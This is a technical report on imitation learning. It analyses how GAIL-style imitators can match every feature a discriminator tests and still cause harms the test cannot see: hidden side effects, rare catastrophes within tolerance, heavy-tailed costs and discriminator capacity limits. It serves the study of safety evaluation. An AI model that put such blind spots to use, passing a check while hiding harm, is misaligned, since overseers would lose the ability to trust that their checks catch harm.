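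In the previous section's 20 by 20 grid with four actions, adding the flag and the variants raises the dimension of the set of occupancy measures from 1,200 to 5,600, if the agent can reach every combination of cell and flag. Matching every visible state-action pair fixes 1,200 of those dimensions and leaves 4,400 free. The unique-optimum exception never applies, because a careless policy with the same visible behavior as the demonstrator has the same value under any visible cost. If the true reward depends only on the flag, the teaching risk is 1.

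History can sometimes substitute for a missing input. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a demonstrator who knows which of five levers is correct in each episode and a learner who does not. After each pull, the learner gets a right-or-wrong signal that is flipped with a fixed probability. Learners that practised in the environment and used the whole history of pulls and signals eventually matched the demonstrator, except when the flipping probability was exactly one half, because the signals then carry no information and no algorithm can succeed. Their experiment hides the input from the policy instead of the discriminator, but the limit is the same. A discriminator with memory can detect a broken vase only if the breakage leaves some trace in the visible run, which the construction rules out.

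Real side effects often leave a trace in the features the discriminator tests. Shards from a broken vase might slow the gripper, or a swinging elbow might add a tenth of a second to a movement. The distributions of those features would then differ slightly, and a good enough discriminator with enough data could detect the difference. But it may not detect a failure to clean up. Even if the demonstrator would have swept up the shards, the recordings contain no sweeping because no vase broke in them, so an imitator that breaks the vase and carries on laying the table can still match them on every tested feature.

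### Why would an imitator choose the careless variant?

The construction does not push the imitator towards harm. The discriminator's score depends only on s and a, so on average it gives no training signal for or against either variant. Some other factor must determine which one the imitator learns.

The learner may break the vase simply by chance. Suppose training ends with a deterministic policy in which a separate coin toss has fixed the variant for each state. A run through n different states then leaves the vase intact with probability 2^(−n). If the elbow can hit the vase in only three of those states, the vase breaks with probability 87.5%. Neural networks rarely behave like separate coin tosses, because they tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If a network ends up with the same variant everywhere, and both variants are equally likely, the vase breaks with probability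 50%.

GAIL's own objective contains a more systematic influence. Besides matching, Ho and Ermon reward the policy's entropy, H(π). This term is the discounted total of −log π(action|state), averaged over runs, and it is larger when a policy spreads its choices more evenly. When matching covers every state-action pair, the term has nothing to decide, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. With the elbow missing from the discriminator's inputs, it alone decides the variant. The entropy at each step splits into the entropy of a and the entropy of v given a, and the second part is

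−q·log q − (1−q)·log(1−q)

The entropy peaks at q = 1/2, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Using both variants equally often does not worsen the match, so any positive weight on the entropy term makes q = 1/2 optimal in every state. After n steps the vase is broken with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 99.9% at n = 10. At γ = 0.99, the expected cost is 98λ, close to the maximum of 99λ.

A designer who knew about the vase could add a penalty κ to each use of the careless variant. With an entropy weight α, the optimum becomes q = 1/(1 + e^(κ/α)). Keeping the vase intact through 1,000 steps with 99% probability requires q of about 0.00001, so the penalty must be about 11.5 times the entropy weight.

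Designers also add secondary objectives, such as small rewards for speed or for saving energy. Suppose swinging the elbow out saves a little energy at each step. With no entropy term, nothing else in the objective depends on v, so the best policy swings the elbow out every time. Saving a millionth of a joule therefore leads to the same harm of 99λ as a large saving. If tucking the elbow used less energy, the same term would protect the vase. In practice, these rewards probably favour the harmful motion more often, because taking care tends to use time and energy, which designers reward saving. The discriminator penalises the swing only if the saving shows up in its inputs, for instance because the gripper moves faster than the demonstrator's.

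### Collisions that the discriminator could read

Imitation learners have been trained to drive, but a crash does not by itself show that the discriminator fails to test for something. If the discriminator's input includes a collision indicator and the imitator still crashes more often than the demonstrator, the imitator has not fully matched a tested feature, because training stopped too early, the network was too small or there were too few recordings.

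Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GAIL on 45-minute recordings from two Californian highways, made at ten frames per second. In simulation, the policy drove one car for up to ten seconds while the other cars replayed their recorded movements. The networks received 51 numbers. Eight described the car and its lane, 40 gave the distance and relative speed of whatever lay along 20 simulated laser beams, and three indicated whether the car had collided, left the road or was driving in reverse. The policy output an acceleration and a turn rate.

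Kuefler and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 1,000 scenes. The GAIL policies had the lowest collision and off-road rates of all the learned drivers and came closest to the human rate of lane changes. Yet the best of them crashed about as often as a rule-based driver that was designed not to crash, probably because the replayed cars braked to avoid hitting the policy's car from behind but otherwise did not react to it. The inputs included a collision indicator, so the discriminator could detect these crashes. They come partly from the simulator and perhaps partly from incomplete matching, but the study does not measure how much each contributes.

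Some of the policy's caution may have come from the stopping rule rather than from matching. Any collision ended the run, and the reward at each step was −log(1−D), where D is high for human-like behaviour (the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention). This reward is always positive, so crashing early lowers the total. With D at 0.5 throughout, the reward is 0.69 per step, and a crash halfway through a 100-step run loses about 35. The stopping rule therefore acts as a secondary objective that discourages crashes. If the reward had been log D, which is always negative, crashing early would have raised the total.

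The study also contains a better candidate for a blind spot. The best GAIL policy oscillated between small left and right turns on straight road, where it could have kept the turn rate at zero. Kuefler and colleagues had left the previous action out of the inputs because policies came to rely on it too heavily. A discriminator that reads one state and one action at a time can hardly distinguish a car that drifts gently left and then gently right from one that twitches ten times a second, if both turn left and right equally often. The harm from jerky steering depends on two successive actions, so it lies largely outside the discriminator class. The example is imperfect because the policy also matched the distribution of turn rates poorly, and the discriminator could detect that mismatch, which incomplete training explains.

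A discriminator with memory could penalise the twitching, but not the broken vase. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) later made up for some of the missing memory by including the car's current acceleration and turn rate in its networks' inputs, which partly reflect the previous action. The paper measured position, speed, lane offset, collisions, hard braking and time off the road, but not jerk, so whether these inputs reduced the twitching is unknown.

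Their policy drove 100 cars at once. Their critic (another name for the discriminator) had no memory and scored each car separately from that car's own sensors. They acknowledge that it could not account for what those sensors miss. If a driver brakes for an obstacle behind a lorry, such a critic cannot tell the braking from an unprovoked stop. This missing input does not hide collisions either, since the collision indicator was still on the critic's list of features.

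### What explicit penalties changed

These policies collided less often than those trained to drive a single car, but still too often. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) therefore added penalties to the critic's score, a method they called reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL). The penalty was 2,000 for a collision or for leaving the road by more than 10 centimetres, and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. A smoother version halved these penalties but began applying them earlier, from half a metre inside the road edge and from braking at 2 metres per second squared. They trained on 15 minutes of highway data and tested on the next 30 minutes, again with 100 cars, in 20-second runs.

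The penalised policies had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less time off the road. The evidence suggests that the penalties helped because training was incomplete, not because the critic was unable to penalise these behaviours itself. The critic's inputs included a collision indicator and the distance to each road edge. Under the paper's convergence theorem, a critic and policy of unlimited capacity trained with the penalties reach the demonstrator's occupancy measure whenever the demonstrations avoid the penalised behaviour. They reach the same limit without the penalties, so an ideal learner would gain nothing from them.

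The improvements also went beyond the penalised behaviour. The cars' positions and speeds stayed closer to the recordings, and their lane changes, following gaps and overall speed distribution became more like those of human drivers. If the earlier policies had already matched every feature the discriminator tested, a penalty could have changed only untested features, and the match on the tested ones could not have improved. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the improvements to penalties guiding exploration away from bad states, which fits a learner that had not yet matched all the tested features.

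*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) divided the task the same way. An imitation loss shaped most of the driving style, and an added reward started to fall when the car came within a metre of another vehicle. Both methods need the designer to identify the harm and the simulator to record it. The same kind of penalty would work for a vase, but only if the designer had anticipated that it might be broken.

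Some imitators that crash often also fail to match ordinary driving. In a dense-highway comparison, *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (2023) found an average of 34.67 collisions for GAIL and 11.43 for behavioural cloning. But GAIL's average speed was about 123 km/h, higher than that of the human drivers it was imitating, so its collisions are poor evidence about the harms that would remain if an imitator did match them.

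### Traffic simulators that match the statistics and still crash

Current traffic simulators match human statistics much more closely, and most no longer use a discriminator. They work like language models, dividing movement into a fixed vocabulary of short steps and learning from recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's next step. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on recordings from Waymo, the self-driving company. GUMP, SMART and CAT-K are learned simulators, and CRAFT is the paper's proposed correction. The divergences between simulated and recorded distributions are multiplied by 100, and zero means a perfect match.

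| | Speed divergence | Divergence in distance to the nearest road user | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0 | 0 | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| GUMP | 4.78 | 11.36 | 4.06% | 36.3% |
| SMART | 1.07 | 0.56 | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K | 1.02 | 0.53 | 3.41% | 15.7% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.92 | 0.69 | 2.46% | 10.8% |

CAT-K matches both distributions, and that of turning speed, slightly better than SMART does, but its road users collide slightly more often. They collide about six times as often as the replayed road users. This barely changes a distribution pooled over all vehicles and moments. If a collision lasts half a second of an eight-second run, the extra 2.85 percentage points of colliding road users shift the distribution of distances by less than 0.2 points. These divergences can also miss collisions because close following and contact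 both count as short distances.

The standard benchmark for such simulators, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, includes collisions. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), it scores how probable the recorded human behaviour is under the simulator, and gives collisions extra weight because they are safety-critical. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports collision scores of about 0.96 for CAT-K and SMART, but warns that simulators that add no new vehicles during long runs have emptier roads and therefore inflated scores. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark's realism score covers only selected road users, whereas their own figures cover all moving road users. A crash between two unselected cars is therefore missing from the score's inputs, just as the vase is missing from the discriminator's.

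CRAFT generates many simulated futures from each recorded scene, labels the failures with fixed driving rules, and trains an evaluator to steer the simulator away from similar moves. It cut the share of scenes with a collision by 31%, but CAT-K's overall realism score, which measures resemblance to the recordings, fell from 0.765 to about 0.719. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the recordings, which come from a single car's sensors and omit whatever those sensors could not detect. A recorded driver may brake for an obstacle missing from the data, and a model trained on such cases learns to stop for no apparent reason.

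That explanation is plausible, but their results do not establish it. CRAFT adds rules about collisions rather than restoring the missing obstacles, and such rules would help just as much if the failures came from small prediction errors accumulating over each run. An evaluator trained on recordings alone raised collisions to 19.9% of scenes, while one trained the same way on simulated futures lowered them to 15.0%. Both explanations predict this, because under either one the failures appear mainly when the simulator runs on its own output.

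*AutoWorld* (2026) suggests that better learning alone can remove many such collisions. On nuPlan, another driving dataset, its simulator had a collision rate of 8.14%, against 23.91% for the next-best method, and spent less time off the road. On the Waymo benchmark, it had the highest realism score (0.7865) among simulators trained by imitation, without fine-tuning on rewards. A gain that large from imitation alone would be hard to explain if earlier methods had already matched the recordings as well as they could.

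## How rare can a catastrophe be and still pass the test?

The discriminator missed the broken vase because it lacked the one input that recorded the breakage. A harm that happens rarely enough can also get past a discriminator that has every input. Training compares averages, which can't be estimated exactly from a finite sample, so every practical test has to allow small differences. A rare but very harmful event can produce a difference that small.

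### One bad run in 200

Suppose that at the start of each run the imitator adopts the demonstrator's policy with probability 1−p and a disastrous policy with probability p. Its occupancy measure is then a mixture:

ρ_im = (1−p)·ρ_dem + p·ρ_dis

For every test function f, it follows that

E_dem[f] − E_im[f] = p · (E_dem[f] − E_dis[f])

Suppose an imitator behaves like the expert except in a fraction p of runs, which are disastrous. If the test functions lie between −1 and 1, their averages over disastrous and expert runs differ by at most 2, so the moment gap is at most 2p for any discriminator class. A designer who accepts a gap of 0.01 therefore accepts p = 0.005, or one disastrous run in 200. If such a run costs a million more than an expert run, the expected cost rises by 5,000. The imitator doesn't need memory to produce this mixture of behavior, because occupancy measures form a convex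 set and some memoryless policy has the mixture as its occupancy measure.

The imitator passes even if the class contains a perfect disaster detector, a function equal to 1 on disastrous state-action pairs and −1 on all others, because the function's average differs by exactly 0.01 between the expert and the imitator. A classifier that receives one state-action pair, equally likely to come from either policy, can identify the source correctly at most 50.25% of the time. Using KL divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, doesn't solve the problem either if the cost has a heavy enough tail.

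This is consistent with the guarantee for costs inside the class. If we spread the million evenly over a run with γ = 0.99, each disastrous step costs 10,000. The cost of any step is then 5,000 + 5,000·f, where f is the detector. The guarantee allows an extra cost of 100 × 5,000 × 0.01 = 5,000, which is exactly what the imitator incurs. The bound is large because the weight on f is large.

Brief catastrophes can be much more frequent and still pass the test. Suppose the arm strikes a bystander at the first step and then lays the table as usual. The first step carries 1% of the occupancy measure, so a strike in a share p of runs changes the average of any test function by at most 0.02p. With a tolerance of 0.01, the arm can strike someone in half of its runs and still pass, even if the class contains a function that detects strikes perfectly. If each strike has a cost of a million, the expected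 cost rises by 500,000.

A tolerance of 0.01 is strict by the standards of the theory. With the three recorded runs that Xu and colleagues used, one part of their estimation error was about 0.42, which would let a catastrophe with p = 0.21 pass. To keep the expected extra loss from a million-unit disaster below 1, the gap would have to be below 0.000002. Reducing that part of the error to this level would take about 130 trillion recorded steps, or some 420,000 years of driving at ten frames per second. The formula overstates the data needed here because it has to cover every bounded function at once, and counting accidents directly takes far less.

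### Matching a mean and a variance exactly

A tolerance isn't necessary for rare disasters if the test covers only a few moments. Suppose the arm presses each plate onto the table, and let x be the force, measured from the demonstrator's average in units of the demonstrator's standard deviation. The discriminator compares the averages of x and x², so the imitator has to match a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It can do so with only two levels of force:

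x = t with probability 1/(1+t²), and x = −1/t otherwise

The mean is t/(1+t²) − (1/t)·t²/(1+t²) = 0. The variance is t²/(1+t²) + (1/t²)·t²/(1+t²) = 1. With t = 100, one press in 10,001 is 100 standard deviations too hard, and the others are 0.01 standard deviations too soft. If the demonstrator averages 10 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, the imitator matches both features exactly by pressing with 9.99 newtons nearly every time and occasionally with 110.

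Cantelli's inequality shows that this is the worst case. For any quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability of a value of t or more is at most 1/(1+t²), and the two-level imitator reaches that limit. Matching the mean and variance therefore gives some protection, because no matched imitator can press that hard more often than once in 10,001 presses. If each broken plate counts as a loss of a million, the expected loss is still about 100 per press.

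If damage grows with the cube of the excess force, the two-level imitator's expected damage increases without bound as t grows, even though the hard presses become rarer. The average of x³ under this imitator is t − 1/t, compared with 0 for a demonstrator whose force varies symmetrically.

The maximum probability of an extreme press falls quickly as the imitator has to match higher moments. The table gives this maximum for an imitator that matches the listed moments exactly, assuming the demonstrator's force follows a normal distribution.

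| Force, in standard deviations above average | Mean and variance matched | First four moments matched | First six moments matched | Demonstrator's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 314 | 1 in 2,331 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 10 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 5,002 | 1 in 161,818 | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 100 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 167 billion | practically zero |

The limits in the four-moment column come from the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and at least 1 for any distribution with variance 1. The extreme press can therefore add at most about 2 to the average. It adds its probability times t⁴, so its probability can be at most about 2/t⁴. A similar argument gives a limit of about 6/t⁶ with six moments. These limits are still far above the demonstrator's own probabilities.

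Higher moments are hard to measure in practice. The two-level imitator would look odd in any sample, because nearly all its presses are identical. A smoother imitator presses 100 standard deviations too hard once in a million presses and otherwise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.995. Its mean and variance still match the demonstrator's. Its true fourth moment is about 103, so an exact test of four moments would reject it. But a sample of 1,000 presses has only a 0.1% chance of containing the extreme one. Without it, the sample fourth moment is around 2.94, which is too close to the demonstrator's 3 to distinguish when the sampling error is about 0.3.

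The construction also depends on features that grow with the force. If every test function lies between −1 and 1, a 110-newton press has the same maximum effect on an average as an equally likely 15-newton press, and an event with probability q changes any average by at most 2q.

### No accidents in m runs

If an accident has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, m runs pass without one with probability (1−p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest p that an accident-free record leaves plausible at the usual 95% level:

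p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Fifty clean runs are consistent with an accident rate of up to 5.8%, and 1,000 clean runs with up to 0.3%. For the mixture with one disaster in 200 runs, a tester needs 598 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. Showing that a million-unit disaster adds less than 1 to the expected cost takes about three million clean runs, which is tens of millions of times fewer than the 130 trillion steps above.

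*BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a controller that teaches a simulated humanoid to follow recorded movements. Most late failures came from a single clip, in which the figure rolls on the floor and then stands up. When 10% of practice runs started in that part of the clip, the controller had no failures in 256 runs. The unchanged version failed 19%, 3.9% and 2.3% of the time at three late checkpoints. The improvement is clear, since a controller with a 2.3% failure rate would get through 256 runs without failing only about once in 400 attempts. But the result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%, and a controller that failed once in 500 runs on average would pass the same test 60% of the time.

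Failures were concentrated in one clip, which also shows that the content of the runs matters. The 3/m bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the test conditions. If the test included no floor rolls, even a thousand runs without a failure would give no information about the failure rate on floor rolls.

Recordings of the demonstrator have the same limitation. If a demonstrator has an accident in 5% of runs, there is a 28% chance that 25 recordings will include no accidents. With so few recordings, nobody can tell whether an imitator that occasionally has an accident has failed to match the demonstrator, or whether the demonstrator also has accidents that the recordings missed.

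The imitator does many more runs in training than in any final test. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) generated 100 runs at each training iteration. Over 400 iterations, or 40,000 runs, a one-in-10,000 disaster would occur about four times, and the discriminator could penalise it each time. A one-in-a-million disaster would probably never occur. The 40,000 runs do not support a bound of 3/40,000 on the final policy's probability of disaster, because the policy changed after every batch and only runs of the finished policy count towards that bound.

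### One coin toss or twenty

The first three tests miss rare events because each allows a tolerance, checks too few moments or has too little data. If the harm depends on the order of events, even an exact match of the occupancy measure may not limit it.

Suppose the arm places 20 plates, each at the left or right end of a long table. The table tips over if all 20 go to the left end, but the state doesn't record where earlier plates went. The demonstrator tosses a coin before each plate, while the imitator tosses a coin once at the start and puts every plate at the same end. At each step, both policies choose left with probability 0.5, so their occupancy measures are identical. Every function of one state and one action therefore has the same average under both.

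The demonstrator puts all 20 plates at the left end with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. The imitator does so with probability 1/2. If a tipped table does harm λ, the expected harm is about λ/1,000,000 for the demonstrator and λ/2 for the imitator.

The state leaves out a record of the past, namely the number of plates at the left end. If the state included this number, the occupancy measures would differ from the second plate onwards. Unlike the hidden flag for the vase, the number can be recovered from the visible actions. The discriminator cannot detect it only because it receives one step at a time.

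The construction requires the demonstrator or the imitator to have memory. If both are memoryless, equal occupancy measures imply the same policy in every state they visit, and therefore the same distribution over whole runs. A memoryless policy couldn't toss one coin and remember the result. Imitators often have some memory. Abbeel and Ng's mixture, which draws one policy at the start of each run, works exactly like the single coin toss. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point to robots that output a chunk of several actions at a time, and so commit to a sequence in advance, as another case.

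Their main concern is a demonstrator who has memory when the imitator has none. Their example has three steps, and its rewards can be read as doses of a drug. At the second step, each patient has a 50% chance of getting a dose. At the third step, a doctor gives a dose only to patients who haven't had one, so everyone receives exactly one. A memoryless imitator can't tell the two groups apart at the third step. If it gives each patient a dose with probability 0.5, it matches the doctor's occupancy measure exactly, and the average is still one dose per patient. But a quarter of the patients get two doses and a quarter get none.

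Lazzati and Metelli measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that in this example every memoryless policy produces a distribution of total doses that is 0.5 away from the doctor's, whatever probability the policy uses at the third step.

The effect is smaller in their experiments on random problems. They generated 50 tasks, each with two states, two actions and five steps, and used demonstrators with memory. Behavioural cloning with a memoryless policy had an average error of 0.099 with 20 recorded runs and 0.068 with 10,000. A version that was given the reward function and tracked the total reward so far reached 0.005. When the demonstrators were memoryless too, ordinary behavioural cloning reached 0.003, which supports the view that the missing memory caused the remaining error.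 Total reward can range from 0 to 5, so an error of 0.068 is modest. But unlike the doctor, these demonstrators were random and had no particular danger to avoid.

More data may not be enough even for an imitator with unlimited memory. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for some tasks, the number of recordings needed to match the distribution of total reward in total variation grows exponentially with the length of the run. In one task with three states and 21 steps, any algorithm trained on 1,048,575 recordings has an expected error of at least 0.18, even if it is given the reward and the transition probabilities. Matching in Wasserstein distance takes far fewer recordings, because small shifts in total reward add little to that distance.

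### The average of the worst runs

Expected cost cannot distinguish a small loss in every run from a large loss in a few. To separate them, researchers often use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level 0.9 it is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. The related value at risk, or VaR, is the cost at which that worst tenth begins. For a random total cost Z,

VaR = the smallest z for which Pr(Z ≤ z) ≥ 0.9

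CVaR = the minimum over ν of ( ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / 0.1 )

The second formula also handles cases where many runs have exactly the same cost. Some papers label the worst tenth 0.9 and others 0.1.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate the difference with a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, and its CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is 100. If the safety budget is 25 per run, the policy meets it on average but reaches four times the budget in the worst tenth. In the mixture above, where one run in 200 has a cost of a million and the others have none, the average is 5,000 and the CVaR over the worst tenth is 50,000. Over the worst hundredth, the CVaR is 500,000.

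Lacotte and colleagues prove more generally that when two policies' occupancy measures are within δ of each other in Wasserstein distance, their CVaR over the worst share α of runs can differ by at least δ/α. For the worst tenth of runs, the difference can therefore be ten times δ. Both policies are memoryless, so if their occupancy measures matched exactly, their CVaRs would be equal.

If a policy has memory, the tails of its cost distribution can differ from the expert's even after an exact match, and even when cost doesn't depend on the order of steps. Suppose the arm places 20 plates per run, and each plate placed at the left end costs one unit. The average cost is 10 units per run whether the arm tosses one coin to choose the end for the whole run or a new coin for each plate. But the worst tenth of runs averages 20 units with one toss and about 13.9 with a toss for each plate. Testing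 the cost of each step doesn't reveal this difference, because it depends on how those costs are grouped into runs.

### Tail costs in trained imitators

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, tested whether GAIL has worse tails than its demonstrators. *RAIL* here stands for risk-averse imitation learning and is unrelated to the driving method of the same name. They trained GAIL on five simulated control tasks, using 18 to 240 recorded runs depending on the task. They then generated 50 runs from each policy and calculated cost as the task's built-in reward with the sign reversed. Lower costs are better, and most are negative.

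| Task | Demonstrator's CVaR | GAIL's CVaR | Demonstrator's VaR | GAIL's VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 5.88 | 9.55 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,755 | −1,758 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −3,432 | −2,688 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −5,403 | −5,314 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −9,840 | −2,641 |

GAIL's worst tenth was worse than the demonstrator's on four of the five tasks, but on Walker it was better by 45% of the demonstrator's figure.

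These results do not show that an imitator can match the tested moments and still have a bad tail, because Santara and colleagues did not report how closely GAIL matched those moments. On Humanoid, GAIL may have fallen short mainly in its worst runs. Its worst tenth earned about 3,300 less reward per run than the demonstrator's worst tenth. If the other runs had matched, the overall averages would have differed by about 330, or roughly 3% of what the demonstrator earns in a good run, and a comparison of averages could easily miss that. But GAIL may also have learned the task less well overall. That is the simpler explanation on Reacher, where the histogram of GAIL's costs shows no heavy tail.

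The sample is also small, since the worst tenth of 50 runs is five runs. A walker that falls almost at once might earn 400, while one that stays up earns about 5,400. One more or one fewer fall among those five runs therefore changes their average by about 1,000, nearly the whole difference between GAIL and the demonstrator on Walker. The same uncertainty affects the four unfavourable results, although histograms of 250 runs also showed heavier tails for GAIL on Hopper and Humanoid.

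Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not find such poor tails. This did not surprise them, because the simulators are deterministic and the policy is the only source of randomness. They also questioned the published formula for one of the gradients in Santara and colleagues' method, which adds the tail cost to GAIL's objective.

Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four tasks. In CartPole, where the learner pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, one of the two pushes had a random strength one time in five, from zero to eight times the normal force. Over the last 100 training iterations, with ten random seeds, GAIL's average reward was 11% below the demonstrator's, but its average over the worst 30% of runs was 63% below. In Hopper and Walker, the noise affected the costs instead of the movement. GAIL's shortfall in Hopper was 11% on average and 12% over the worst 30% of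 runs, and in Walker it was 14% and 17%.

CartPole comes closest to a case where the average looks acceptable and the tail does not. When Lacotte and colleagues kept only the ten best of the last 100 policies, the shortfalls fell to 2% on average and 12% in the tail. But they chose the ten best separately for each measure, so the two figures may come from different policies. With an 11% shortfall in the average, we also can't tell how much of the tail problem would remain after closer matching. A direct test would measure both the moment gap on fresh runs and the CVaR for the same finished policy.

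Imitation research has recently begun to report tail costs more often. *SafeMIL* (2025) presents a method that learns from recordings that include undesirable runs, and reports lower costs than the alternatives over the worst 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of runs. This result compares imitators with one another, so it doesn't show what tail costs remain after exact matching. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) builds CVaR limits into training. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) still describes the discussion of policy failures in imitation learning as "nascent".

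Safe reinforcement learning offers better measurements of tails behind acceptable averages. The learner maximises a known reward while keeping its average safety cost within a budget. It has no demonstrator, but the constraint resembles a matched moment because it controls an average and ignores how the cost is spread over runs. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a budget of 25 per run and 100 test runs for each trained policy. The worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their bad tails are unsurprising. The exception was the CPO algorithm, which on one task averaged 19 across all runs and 139 in the worst tenth, so about 73% of its total cost came from one run in ten.

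CPO earned little reward on that task, so it is not an example of a competent policy with a hidden tail. *BCPPO* (2026) examined a larger set of 175 trained policies and found 18 that met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. Most combinations of method and task did not show the pattern.

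## Can a large neural-network discriminator be fooled as well?

A discriminator that receives every variable and has unlimited data can also miss a harm if it cannot compute the function of those variables that describes the harm. Suppose a pedestrian is present half the time, regardless of how the car drives, and both the demonstrator and the imitator drive fast half the time. The demonstrator drives fast only when the road is clear, and the imitator drives fast only when a pedestrian is present. The table gives the share of time each spends in the four combinations of speed and pedestrian presence.

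| | Car fast | Car slow |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | demonstrator 0, imitator 0.5 | demonstrator 0.5, imitator 0 |
| Road clear | demonstrator 0.5, imitator 0 | demonstrator 0, imitator 0.5 |

Let the discriminator class consist of all functions g(s) + h(a), where g depends only on the road and h only on the speed. Both may be networks of any size. The average of g depends only on how often a pedestrian is present, and the average of h only on how often the car is fast. Each happens half the time for both drivers, so the moment gap is zero. But the share of dangerous moments is 0 for the demonstrator and 0.5 for the imitator. If each dangerous moment adds harm λ, the imitator's expected discounted harm is 50λ higher at γ = 0.99. The harm depends on the product of the two variables, as it did in Klein and colleagues' example with two viewpoints.

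This can happen even when pedestrians are rare. Suppose they are present 1% of the time, and the demonstrator drives slowly 10% of the time, including whenever a pedestrian is present. An imitator can pass every pedestrian at full speed and still match that 10% by driving slowly on empty road.

Adding a single hidden unit removes this blind spot. The unit computes max(0, s + a − 1), where s is 1 for "pedestrian present", a is 1 for "fast", and each is 0 otherwise. Its output is 1 for the dangerous combination and 0 for the other three.

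### Parity

The table is the smallest case of a construction that works for any number of variables. A string of n bits has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s, and odd parity otherwise. If we draw one string at random from all the even ones and another from all the odd ones, and hide any one bit of each, the remaining n−1 bits are uniformly random in both cases. This is because, for any values of those bits, one value of the hidden bit makes the string even and the other makes it odd. Every function of n−1 bits therefore has the same average under both distributions, and so does every sum of such functions.

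To turn this into a task, 19 random bits can describe the state and a 20th can be the action. The demonstrator always picks the action that makes the total even, and the imitator always picks the other one. If only the demonstrator's choice is safe, the imitator does harm at every step, yet every function of 19 or fewer of the bits has the same average under both policies. Distributions over 20-bit strings have 1,048,575 dimensions, and these tests fix all but one of them. The two policies differ only along that dimension, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The number of free dimensions, which the second section of this report counted for occupancy measures, is therefore a poor measure of how much harm they allow.

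Parity does not defeat a neural network in principle. Let k be the number of 1s. The zigzag function

max(0, k) − 2·max(0, k−1) + 2·max(0, k−2) − …

continued up to k−19, equals 0 when k is even and 1 when k is odd, and it needs only 20 hidden units. GAIL's discriminator had two layers of 100. Learning parity is harder than representing it, because a network whose output depends on only 19 of the bits does no better than a constant, so training gets little help from partial solutions.

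### What a fixed number of parameters can distinguish

A larger network can compute more functions, but any fixed size leaves some out. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, put a number on this for the image-producing networks from which GAIL borrowed its design. Take any target distribution, draw m samples from it, and let the generator do nothing but return one of those m samples at random. Their Corollary 3.2 states that the moment gap between the target and this generator is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), once

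m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

Here p is the number of parameters in the discriminator, L limits how fast its output changes as the parameters change, and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The formula is for test functions with outputs between 0 and 1; the full version covers other objectives, including the logarithmic one.)

The proof works by counting discriminators. For one fixed test function, the probability that the average over m samples differs from the target's true average by more than ε shrinks like e^(−mε²). There are infinitely many networks with p parameters, but networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so a finite grid of roughly e^(p·log(Lp/ε)) networks approximates all of them. Once mε² exceeds p·log(Lp/ε) by a constant factor, the sample average is probably within ε of the target's true average for every network in the grid.

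Even if the target has infinitely many possible outputs and the generator has only m, no discriminator of that size can distinguish the two by more than ε. Arora and colleagues point out that more samples do not help the discriminator, because its number of parameters limits it.

In imitation learning, the m samples may omit rare protective behaviour. Even without this theorem, we know that a single rare behaviour can go missing undetected, because its absence can fall within the test's tolerance, as one disastrous run in 200 did. The corollary shows that many rare behaviours can go missing together. Suppose a demonstrator has a separate response to each of 100m kinds of hazard, all equally common. The m samples include at most one kind in a hundred, so at least 99% of the responses are missing, even though together they fill nearly all of the demonstrator's time.

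### A policy has to act in every state

An image generator can leave out most images, but a driving policy has to act in every hazard the environment produces. The corollary's m-sample distribution is therefore usually not the occupancy measure of any policy.

The same counting argument works if the states come from the environment and only the actions differ. Suppose 33 yes-or-no facts describe the state, with all 8.6 billion combinations equally likely. A separate coin toss for each state decides in advance which of two actions is safe. The demonstrator always takes the safe action. The imitator ignores the state and tosses a coin, so it acts dangerously half the time.

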